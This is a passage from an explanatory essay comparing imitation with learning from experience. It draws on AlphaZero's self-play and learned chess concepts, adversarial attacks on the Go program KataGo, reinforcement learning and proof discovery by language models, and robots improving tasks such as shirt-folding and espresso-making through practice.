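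Choosing movements with uncertain outcomes worked partly because the object was almost the only unknown in the simulation. In a kitchen, such a robot might keep watching something unpredictable but useless, such as leaves moving outside a window. The planner also needed some random movements to make its experience varied enough.

### Copying and acting compared

Amos and colleagues come closest to testing whether an agent forms a better world model by choosing its own actions, but both of their networks learned to predict sensations rather than to imitate a person. None of the experiments above compares the representations of a network trained by imitation with those of a network trained by reinforcement learning in the same environment.

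The houses that Wijmans and colleagues used would suit such a test. Researchers could record the trained agents' journeys, train a second network to copy them, and check whether its memory held an equally good map. If both networks navigated equally well, their maps might be similar, since Richens and colleagues' theorem about competent agents applies however an agent was trained. The maps would be most likely to differ in places where the original agents rarely went.

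Comparisons suggest that the variety of the data matters at least as much as who produced it. Othello-GPT represented the board more accurately after learning from random games than from championship games, though it also had far more random games. The taxi network formed its best map from random walks, and the hand learned more about shape from varied movements than from a fixed routine. An agent that chooses its own actions can create this variety and look for it where its model is weakest, while an imitator depends on someone else having recorded it.

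The experiments provide less evidence about whether acting produces concepts that people lack, because the researchers looked only for familiar things, such as boards, walls and shapes. Researchers have also looked for less familiar concepts in the chess program AlphaZero.

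## Self-play in Go and chess and the concepts it produced

Hinton, Sutton and Silver all base part of their case on game-playing programs from Google DeepMind. AlphaGo learned the board game Go first from expert games and then by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing itself, and AlphaZero used the same method for chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go. Their performance clearly went beyond imitation. It is harder to establish that they formed concepts people lack, or that a robot could learn in the same way.

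In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They try to enclose territory, and they capture a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it.

### A program that copies its own search

The network in AlphaGo Zero produces two outputs for each position. One, $p$, gives a probability for each possible move. The other, $v$, estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The program improves on both by searching through possible continuations. On each pass, it follows a line of moves to a new position, runs the network there, and uses the resulting $v$ to update an average for each move along the line. At each step of the line, it picks the move with the highest

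$$Q(a)+c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average result of move $a$ so far for the player making it, $N(a)$ is the number of passes in which the program has tried it, $N$ is the total for all moves in that position, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks for each move as the program tries that move more often.

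Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70% and move B 30%, but A leads to positions worth −0.4 and B to positions worth 0.3. With $c=1.5$, about 13 of the first 100 passes go to A and 87 to B. The program then chooses its actual move, usually in proportion to these numbers, and plays on until the game ends with a result $z$ of 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, training lowers

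$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln p(a)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the share of passes that went to move $a$. The first part trains the network to predict the winner. The second is the formula for behavioural cloning, with the search as the demonstrator. In the example, it equals 1.09 at first and falls to 0.39 if the network learns to give A 13% and B 87%. The next search then starts from better probabilities and can improve on those too.

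Self-play still uses imitation, but it avoids a limit of imitating human experts, whose recorded games don't improve as the learner does. AlphaGo Zero trains its network to imitate moves chosen by a search that uses the network. This search usually plays better than the network alone, and it improves as the network does. Training on the results of finished games also keeps the network and search from reinforcing each other's errors.

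*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes a chess version of this loop with a million training steps. Each step used 4,096 positions sampled from the latest million positions of self-play. After every 1,000 steps, the newest network took over playing the games.

### With and without human games

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. A later version, AlphaGo Master, beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaGo Zero the rules but no human games. After three days of training, it won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee. The computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote, in a commentary quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns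 without help from humans* (2017), that programs that learn by reinforcement can be far stronger than ones built on human knowledge.

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because the program also had a better network design. For a fairer comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict moves from human games. This network predicted professional players' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of starting to train.

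This comparison sets pure imitation against pure self-play, so it doesn't show that starting with human games does harm. AlphaGo Master started with human games before playing itself, and a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. But Master also used features its designers wrote by hand. The result suggests that human games gave no lasting advantage in Go, which supports Sutton, but it doesn't settle his disagreement with Hinton about whether such games hold a system back.

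### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it toward the edge. Players knew the technique well, but AlphaGo used it on the fifth line from the edge, where they rarely did because it lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the side. Silver said afterwards that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a person playing the move at about one in 10,000.

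A network that copied people would therefore almost never have played this move. Lowering the temperature lets chess networks play better than the people they copy, through something like a majority vote, but here it would have made the move even rarer. AlphaGo played it because its search, guided by judgements learned partly from self-play, rated it above the moves people would expect.

Move 37 is strong evidence that AlphaGo could do more than imitate people, but weaker evidence that it had formed a new concept, because the move used a familiar technique in an unfamiliar place. A player can also find an excellent move through calculation alone. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether such programs have concepts that people lack.

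### Human concepts without human games

McGrath and colleagues first looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network, such as whether a player is in check or how safe the king is. They ran about 100,000 positions from human games through the network and trained simple probes to predict these concepts from its activity. They repeated this for every layer and for many points in training. They wrote 116 of the concepts themselves and took others from Stockfish, a conventional chess program.

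Although AlphaZero was trained without human games, the probes could detect many of these concepts in the trained network. They did much worse on an untrained network and on the raw input, so training had made the information easier to extract. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly.

The team also used concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate $v$. The number and value of the pieces began to matter after about 2,000 training steps, while king safety, mobility and threats became important mainly after 32,000. The values the team fitted to each kind of piece had settled close to those in chess textbooks by 128,000 steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a member of the team, noticed the same order in games between versions of AlphaZero. The 16,000-step version misjudged exchanges of pieces and lost all 100 games to the 32,000-step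 version. The 64,000-step version was better than the 32,000-step version mainly at judging attacks on the king.

These concepts probably emerged because they help any player, human or machine, win at chess. An agent that learns from experience can therefore arrive at concepts that people already have. However, the team did not alter the network's activity to test whether the network uses the information that the probes detected.

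AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from that of human players. At the start of training, it chose its first move almost evenly from the 20 legal ones, and by the end its choices were about as varied as an even choice among seven. In recorded human games, first moves became more varied over time, from the equivalent of 1.3 equally likely moves between 1400 and 1800 to 3.7 in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero's preferences also differed between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, it strongly preferred one reply for Black in two runs and another reply in two others. Many experts consider those replies equally good.

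Some human concepts, including Stockfish's assessment of threats, became harder to read from AlphaZero's network as it improved. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something similar in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Probes read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. A failed probe can't show whether the deeper layers use concepts that people lack or just turn a familiar assessment into a choice of move.

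### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, therefore searched for concepts without starting from human labels. They chose positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's search produced a line of play that it chose and others that it rejected. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activity after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ its activity at the same point of a rejected line. The team looked for a vector $v_c$, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, for which

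$$v_c\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v_c\cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step. Such a vector might represent something that AlphaZero was trying to bring about. For plans that avoid something, the team reversed the inequality.

Many of these vectors were useless, so the team tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to match the final version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. It improved more than when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

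To check for novelty, the team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. In one late layer, the activity from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The team kept a concept only if the main directions from AlphaZero's games always reproduced its vector more accurately than the same number from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. However, the test measures only what appears in human games, and a grandmaster might understand an idea but seldom get to use it.

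Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions without any explanation in words, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
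| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up a queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they would not normally combine the two for an advantage that develops so slowly.

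The study is good evidence that AlphaZero's play contained useful ideas that even world champions initially missed. It is less clear whether each idea is a single concept, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what some of the puzzles for one concept have in common. With only four participants, the improvement could partly reflect easier puzzles in the second round. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied other AlphaZero moves would have helped rule this out.

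Professional Go players appear to have learned from Go programs. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, to estimate who would end up controlling each part of the board, and measured how strongly control of one area depended on control of others. This "tension" was highest in 2016–2019, just after AlphaGo's victory, and has since stayed above its pre-2016 level. Professionals now leave more of the board unsettled at once, almost as much as Leela Zero, a self-taught program, does.

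The increase began after 2008, when weaker programs were already improving, so AlphaGo can't be its only cause. But if people did learn this style from programs, they may also be able to learn other concepts that programs develop without imitating human data.

### Gaps in superhuman play

A program can play Go better than any human and still misjudge positions that an amateur understands. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker to exploit KataGo, which learned mainly through self-play. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to human amateurs. Human experts can copy its strategy, which also works against some other strong programs.

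The attacker lets KataGo surround a group of the attacker's stones with a ring, then surrounds the ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo misses many chances to save the ring and, many moves after the game is lost, still rates its position as winning. The network probably evaluates a group's safety by a rule that works for ordinary groups but fails when the group forms a loop. Ordinary self-play rarely produces such loops, so the network has few examples to learn from.

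*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to close this gap. KataGo's developers had already tried the first, starting a small share of self-play games from positions with such rings. The resulting networks never lost to the original attacker. But after further training, an attacker using larger rings beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker used a different trick to beat an earlier network, getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

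For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated nine times between training KataGo against an attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The last attacker still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. More search can therefore compensate for some of the network's mistakes.

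The third defence was a new network design. KataGo's network processed the board through local patches, which might have made large rings hard to recognise. The team trained a program with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board, but it also lost 78% of games to an adapted attacker. The team still suspects self-play itself, since a program that plays only opponents with the same weakness gets little training that would correct it.

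KataGo's training has continued into 2026, and its software now supports transformers, which make it stronger for the same amount of computing. The experiment with the vision transformer suggests that switching to transformers won't remove the weakness on its own. Tseng and colleagues propose training against a much wider range of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while others attack it. The second idea resembles Sutton's, and the experiments give it some support, because defending against any one fixed attack took little computing.

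### What a robot would need

Self-play in Go works under conditions that a robot has only partly:

| | Go program | Robot in a simulator | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules for what each action does | Yes | Yes, but only for the simulated world | No |
| Free return to an earlier situation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Certain result | Yes | Yes, if somebody can define success | Sometimes, if sensors can check it |
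| Opponent that improves with the learner | Yes | Only in contests, or if something sets harder tasks | The same |

Exact rules are the feature of Go and chess that matters most for world models. AlphaZero was given the rules, which specify the effect of every move, so it had to learn only which moves and positions were good. A robot also has to learn the effects of its actions, such as what happens when it pushes an object. MuZero learned its model without being given the rules, but it did so in games, where the same action in the same situation has predictable effects.

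Search can also make a learned model's errors worse. Suppose a robot compares 100 pushes that would all work equally well, and its model's estimates of how close each will bring the cup to the mark are randomly off by about 1 cm. The push that looks best will on average look 2.5 cm better than it is, because the search selects the push with the largest error in its favor. This happened to Amigo and colleagues' humanoid, which learned movements that made the box jump into its hand in the model but not in reality.

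If the robot searched with real pushes instead, 100 passes at 30 seconds each would take 50 minutes for a single decision. Somebody would also have to restore the scene exactly after each pass, which would be impossible if a push broke the cup.

The rules of Go determine who won a game, but a robot's camera may record a success when the cup it was moving has stopped short of its target. Suppose a beginner robot succeeds in 1% of its attempts, and the camera recognises every success but also wrongly records a success in 5% of the failures. Only about one in six recorded successes would be real, so the robot would learn mostly from failures labelled as successes.

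An opponent of equal strength also makes each result informative, because a program that wins about half its games gets close to one bit of information from each. But when AlphaZero with 32,000 training steps played the version with 16,000, anyone could have predicted the result after the first few games. A cup doesn't become harder to push as a robot improves, so a person or another program has to choose tasks that the robot sometimes fails. However, the physical world doesn't share the robot's blind spots, so a spilled drink or a new kind of mug may expose a gap that an identical opponent never would.

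AlphaGo Zero discovered consequences of the rules of Go that no person had worked out. But even with all four conditions met, self-play in Go could not show that an agent can gain information that people did not already have, because both players see the whole board and the rules already determine which moves win, though working that out takes enormous computation.

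## Language models that go beyond human text without a body

A computer can check a mathematical proof, or test whether a program works, as reliably as it can score a game of Go, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. A language model can therefore practise mathematics and programming much as AlphaZero practised chess, although it starts from human text. If this practice takes the model past what people know, an agent doesn't need a body to go beyond imitation, at least in fields like these.

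### Learning from checked answers

Language models first learn to imitate text, which produces a base model, and are then trained with reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces reinforcement learning to three ideas: the model makes several attempts at a problem, something outside the model evaluates them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

The evaluator, or verifier, can be an exact program that compares the final answer with the right one, runs tests on code or checks a proof. It can also be another network that has learned to judge answers, which can handle problems that have no exact test but may make mistakes.

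Suppose a model makes eight attempts to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 20, writing out its reasoning each time. Two attempts end with 210, which is right, and get a reward of 1. The other six get 0. Each attempt's credit, $A_i$, is its reward minus the group's average. Training changes the network in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\sum_t\nabla\ln\pi(w_{i,t}\mid x,w_{i,1},\dots,w_{i,t-1},\theta)$$

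where $x$ is the problem and $w_{i,t}$ is word $t$ of attempt $i$. This makes every word of the two correct attempts more probable, including any that were useless or mistaken. Over thousands of problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a sum, gain more than habits that don't.

The model generates these attempts itself, so it learns from the results of its own actions. The verifier's signal is also more definite than the inconsistent beliefs Hinton hopes models can learn from, because it shows which attempts failed.

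If all eight attempts fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The chance that at least one of the eight succeeds is only 0.8% for a problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, but 90% for one it solves once in four. The model therefore learns mostly from problems it already solves sometimes, which raises the question of whether practice teaches it anything new.

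### What the base model could already do

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving both many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem is

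$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

For example, suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts. After training, it always solves six of them and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems given enough attempts.

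Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures, using open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On the Minerva set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

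A model given many attempts may also reach a right answer by luck, so the team read the reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

The team also found that the trained model produced solutions the base model was likely to write. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ways of reasoning.

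One comparison showed that a model can gain more from imitating a stronger model than from its own practice. A small model that had learned to copy solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each had. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't show that imitation alone can produce such ability.

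Whether a base model "could already" solve a problem depends on how many attempts are reasonable. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random words would eventually contain a correct solution, but they consider 128 or 1,024 attempts realistic. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If practice raises its success on each step to 95%, it would solve the problem 36% of the time. For practical purposes, the model has gained a new ability, even though it could already do each step.

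*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this argument and reports theory and experiments showing that reinforcement learning can combine simple steps the model can already manage into long solutions. It also cites other work in which pass@k rose substantially after training, so Yue and colleagues' result doesn't hold for every model and method.

The choice of training problems may explain some of the disagreement. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can exceed its base model's limit if it trains on easier problems before harder ones. In the example above, only about one in 130,000 sets of eight attempts at a 20-step problem would include a success, so the model would almost never learn from it. With a four-step problem, 40% of sets would. Once the model could reliably solve four-step problems, it could move on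 to eight-step ones.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) compares several explanations by intervening on one trained model's base model as it works on hard competition problems. According to its subtitle, reinforcement learning adds "a few decisions the base model would not make".

Yue and colleagues compared solutions by perplexity, which averages over all the words (a lower number means the text is more predictable to the model). This average can hide a few unlikely choices that a solution depends on. Suppose a solution has 2,000 words, and the base model would give 1,997 of them a probability of 80% each. The other three are choices of method, with a probability of 1% each. The base model would make all three choices about once in a million attempts, but they raise the perplexity only from 1.25 to 1.26, so the solution looks like something the model would readily write. This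 weakens that part of their evidence, which also came from just two problems, but it doesn't affect their counts of solved problems.

The dispute is therefore partly about how rare a success has to be before it counts as a new ability. That question matters less for discovering new knowledge. Pass@k requires a way to recognise the right attempt, and a proof checker provides one even for a problem that nobody has solved. So a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts can discover a theorem, whether or not its training taught it a new way of reasoning.

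### Proofs that nobody had written

Language models have discovered many such theorems. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's models solved the unit distance problem, the problem of finding how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model not trained specifically for mathematics.

In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. When ripples on a pond meet at a point, the water there can briefly rise very high. Roughly, the conjecture is that such extreme focusing can't last, so at a typical moment the wave is much milder. It implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a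 needle needs to turn in every direction.

Mathematicians had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that the model's proof covers every dimension and that its key step is a newly constructed auxiliary equation. OpenAI obtained the proof on October 18 and the next day had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, even if nobody has understood it.

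OpenAI also announced a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis sets a limit on how quickly any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. Most experts believed it, and hundreds of papers had assumed it, as 杨 notes. A system that could only repeat the prevailing view in its training text would have called the hypothesis true. In this respect the proof resembles AlphaGo's move 37, which people would almost never have played.

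A month later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every place in a network. If three towns could be joined by roads costing 1, 2 and 3, for example, it would consist of the first two roads. The new algorithm is the first to find one without random choices in linear time, meaning that the number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

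According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the best earlier algorithm without random choices was slower than the new one only by a factor that grows extraordinarily slowly. That factor is less than 5 for any network that a computer could store, so the practical gain may be small. But the problem had been open for decades, and Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on it. Khanna and his colleagues wrote that the main ideas came entirely from the model GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

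These results show that a system that began by copying human text can discover things no person knew, even without a body. Sutton's objection that language models have nothing to test their predictions against doesn't apply when a verifier can reject a wrong proof.

It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to reinforcement learning. After OpenAI released an earlier set of results on October 6, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the company had not explained its procedure or given its failure rate. He thought the system might be a step toward general intelligence, or might depend on Lean and on fields where software can check the answers. The minimum spanning tree algorithm came from a model the public can use, so researchers can at least study what that model does. But people can also check an algorithm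 that has a proof, so this result leaves Marcus's question about other fields open.

The evidence about new concepts is mixed. The October 6 release contained 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for much of her career, said the model's proof felt like the work of "someone who’s on psychedelics". Aaronson added that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs in the release.

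A proof can be hard to follow because its ideas are new or because its explanation is poor. Moshkovitz also complained about the explanation, including references to earlier work without discussing it. In other cases the ideas are partly familiar. On November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that the permanent, a formula for tables of numbers, is much harder to compute than the determinant, a similar formula. Aaronson thought the two proofs looked similar, with a difficult new step followed by what he called "the oldest trick in the book", diagonalisation.

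People can test whether a proof contains a new concept by trying to learn it and use it on other problems, much as grandmasters tried to learn AlphaZero's ideas. OpenAI has asked outside experts to organise groups to study its October 26 results, which it calls "raw research data".

The information the models needed was already in human text, whatever concepts their proofs contain. A theorem follows from axioms and definitions that people had written down, just as the best move in Go follows from the rules, so proving it requires no observation.

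Facts about the physical world don't follow from axioms in this way. In September, Scientific American reported that an OpenAI model had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up". In rare cases the equations give a fluid infinite speed at some point, which can't happen in nature. The proof is a new discovery about the equations, and it shows that they can't fully describe real fluids. People would still need experiments, or a better theory that experiments support, to find out what water does in those cases.

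A language model without a body could run such an experiment by controlling a telescope or sending instructions to a laboratory, like the agents Silver and Sutton describe. But some part of the system still has to affect the world or measure it.

### What text may leave out

People have written a lot about the physical world, including that mugs break and ice is slippery, but much less about how tightly to hold a wet mug, because anyone who needs to know can feel it.

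In 2025 Xu and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that lacking a body may affect what language models learn about words. They compared people's ratings of more than 4,000 words with ratings by several models, including versions of GPT and Gemini. Some ratings covered qualities such as pleasantness, and others covered how far people experience a thing through each sense or through movements of body parts such as the hand or foot. The models' ratings matched people's best on features unrelated to sensing or moving, less well on sensory features, and worst on movement features. Models also trained on images came closer to people's ratings on visual features.

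This suggests that text leaves gaps, and that other data can fill some of them. But the study measured how well models reproduce the judgements of people who have bodies. A model could misjudge how strongly people associate a mug with their hands and still predict correctly how far the mug will slide, or match every rating and be unable to pick the mug up. The models in the study are also much weaker than today's, which learn from more than text.

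Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests action more directly. The company had language models write and run code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model practiced for five episodes and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. It kept only the notes and code it had written during practice.

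GPT-6.2 Astra, the model behind the minimum spanning tree algorithm, succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

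The successes count against the idea that a system needs long experience in a body before it can control one. But they don't show what a model can learn from text alone. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, had learned from first-person video and recordings of remotely controlled robots, as Vedder notes. The five practice episodes also gave the model experience of acting, though it stored what it learned in files instead of its weights. The objects in the test were simulated by a physics program that people wrote, so the models did not have to cope with everything a real dishwasher might do.

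A model can fail even when it has the knowledge it needs. In another set of simulated tasks, a model recognised a pot but held it awkwardly. When someone told it to hold the pot by the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Many texts mention that pots have handles for lifting them, so the model's problem was applying this knowledge, and more text about pots might not have helped.

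The same tests show how much a model can depend on knowing the results of its own actions. GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of what it had already tried. Without the record, it succeeded in only two. In the other two, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it. Four layouts are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the repetition shows that the model lacked knowledge of what it had already tried. When researchers removed feedback about how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6.

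All four language models in these October tests did better than a specialised robot policy at following instructions and understanding space, but worse at complex handling, such as opening doors and pouring. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by late November, language models ranked first and second in an index that combines several robot benchmarks, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. On five of those benchmarks, the best system could do 43% of the tasks at least four times in five, up from 25% three months earlier.

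Playground adds that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Progress is so fast, though, that today's failures with dishes and laundry are weak evidence of a lasting limit. Missing information about particular objects is a different kind of limit, because better reasoning can't supply it. A robot controlled by a language model will still have to look into an opaque mug or lift it to find out whether it is full, however much the model has read.

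## What robots have learned from their own practice

Robots already get better at physical tasks such as folding shirts and making espresso by practising them. Most of these robots copied people first, so it takes some care to work out what practice added, and whether it made a robot better than the people it copied or only brought it closer to their level.

### Learning which actions went well

In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence published RECAP, a method that combines copying with practice. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it to train a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model, which gives the paper its title, sent 50 commands a second to two arms with two-fingered grippers.

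The team first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then on demonstrations of one task, such as folding laundry. Next, the robot attempted the task itself, and people judged whether each attempt had succeeded. During some attempts, an operator watched and took over when the robot had difficulty, as in DAgger.

A single verdict on a ten-minute attempt reveals little about which of its 30,000 commands helped. A second network therefore learned to estimate how much longer the robot would need. Each step costs a reward of −1, a failure costs a large extra penalty, and the estimate $V$ is the total reward still to come. The team graded the robot's actions over a stretch of $N$ steps by how much better things went than expected:

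$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot senses at step $t$. This is the surprise from Sutton's temporal-difference learning, added up over several steps. For example, counting in seconds, suppose the network expects a shirt to take another 100 seconds. Five seconds later the robot has flattened a sleeve, and the estimate is 85. Then $A=-5-85+100=10$, so the robot has gained ten seconds. If it had crumpled the sleeve and the estimate had risen to 110, $A$ would be −15.

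Finally, the team trained the model to copy all the recorded actions, good and bad, with a label beside each one. They labelled an action "Advantage: positive" if $A$ was above a threshold or the action was a human correction, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When the robot works, the model is given the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went well. This is still a form of behavioural cloning, but the robot now copies the better part of its own behaviour as well as people's. Robots trained on the same data with two standard reinforcement learning methods folded far fewer T-shirts and shorts per hour.

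The espresso task requires the robot to grind beans, press the grounds, lock their holder into a commercial machine and serve a double shot within 200 seconds. In the hardest laundry task, it has 500 seconds to fold a button-up shirt. Practice more than doubled successes per hour in both tasks and roughly halved the failures, compared with the same model after training on demonstrations of the task. The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time in every task except the one with varied laundry. In a separate run, it made espresso for 13 hours.

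The robots also improved without human corrections. In the task with T-shirts and shorts, they learned only from their own attempts, 300 in each of two rounds, and folded 50% more items per hour. At the maximum of 200 seconds per attempt, four robots could have finished all 600 in about eight hours. In another test, the team laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it incorrectly, with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

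Amin and colleagues wanted robots to become faster and more reliable than people operating them by remote control. But their figures compare versions of the model with each other, so they don't show that the robot outperformed the operators who taught it.

There is better evidence that practice added information. The robot's own failures provide data on how it comes to drop the coffee holder, which a skilled operator who never drops it can't provide. The network that estimates the remaining time learns from these failures.

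### Moves that nobody demonstrated

*SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) describes a policy that learned a way of doing its task not shown in its demonstrations. The policy first learned to copy demonstrations in a simulator, then practised there with a reward for success and none for failure. In every demonstration of moving a can next to a pot, the arm gripped the can, carried it and put it down. After practice, the policy pushed the can across the table instead. It found the same shortcut, which the paper calls a "pushcut", when it had to place one object to the right of another.

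Pushing and carrying earned the same reward, so the policy was free to depart from the demonstrators' method. It learned through practice that pushing worked, which the demonstrations had not shown. But people already know how to slide a glass across a table, so this is weak evidence of a new concept. The policy still failed at the can task in almost 40% of tests, so it probably had not surpassed its demonstrators.

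The amount of imitation beforehand made a large difference. Averaged over five simulated tasks, the success rates were:

| Demonstrations per task | After imitation | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

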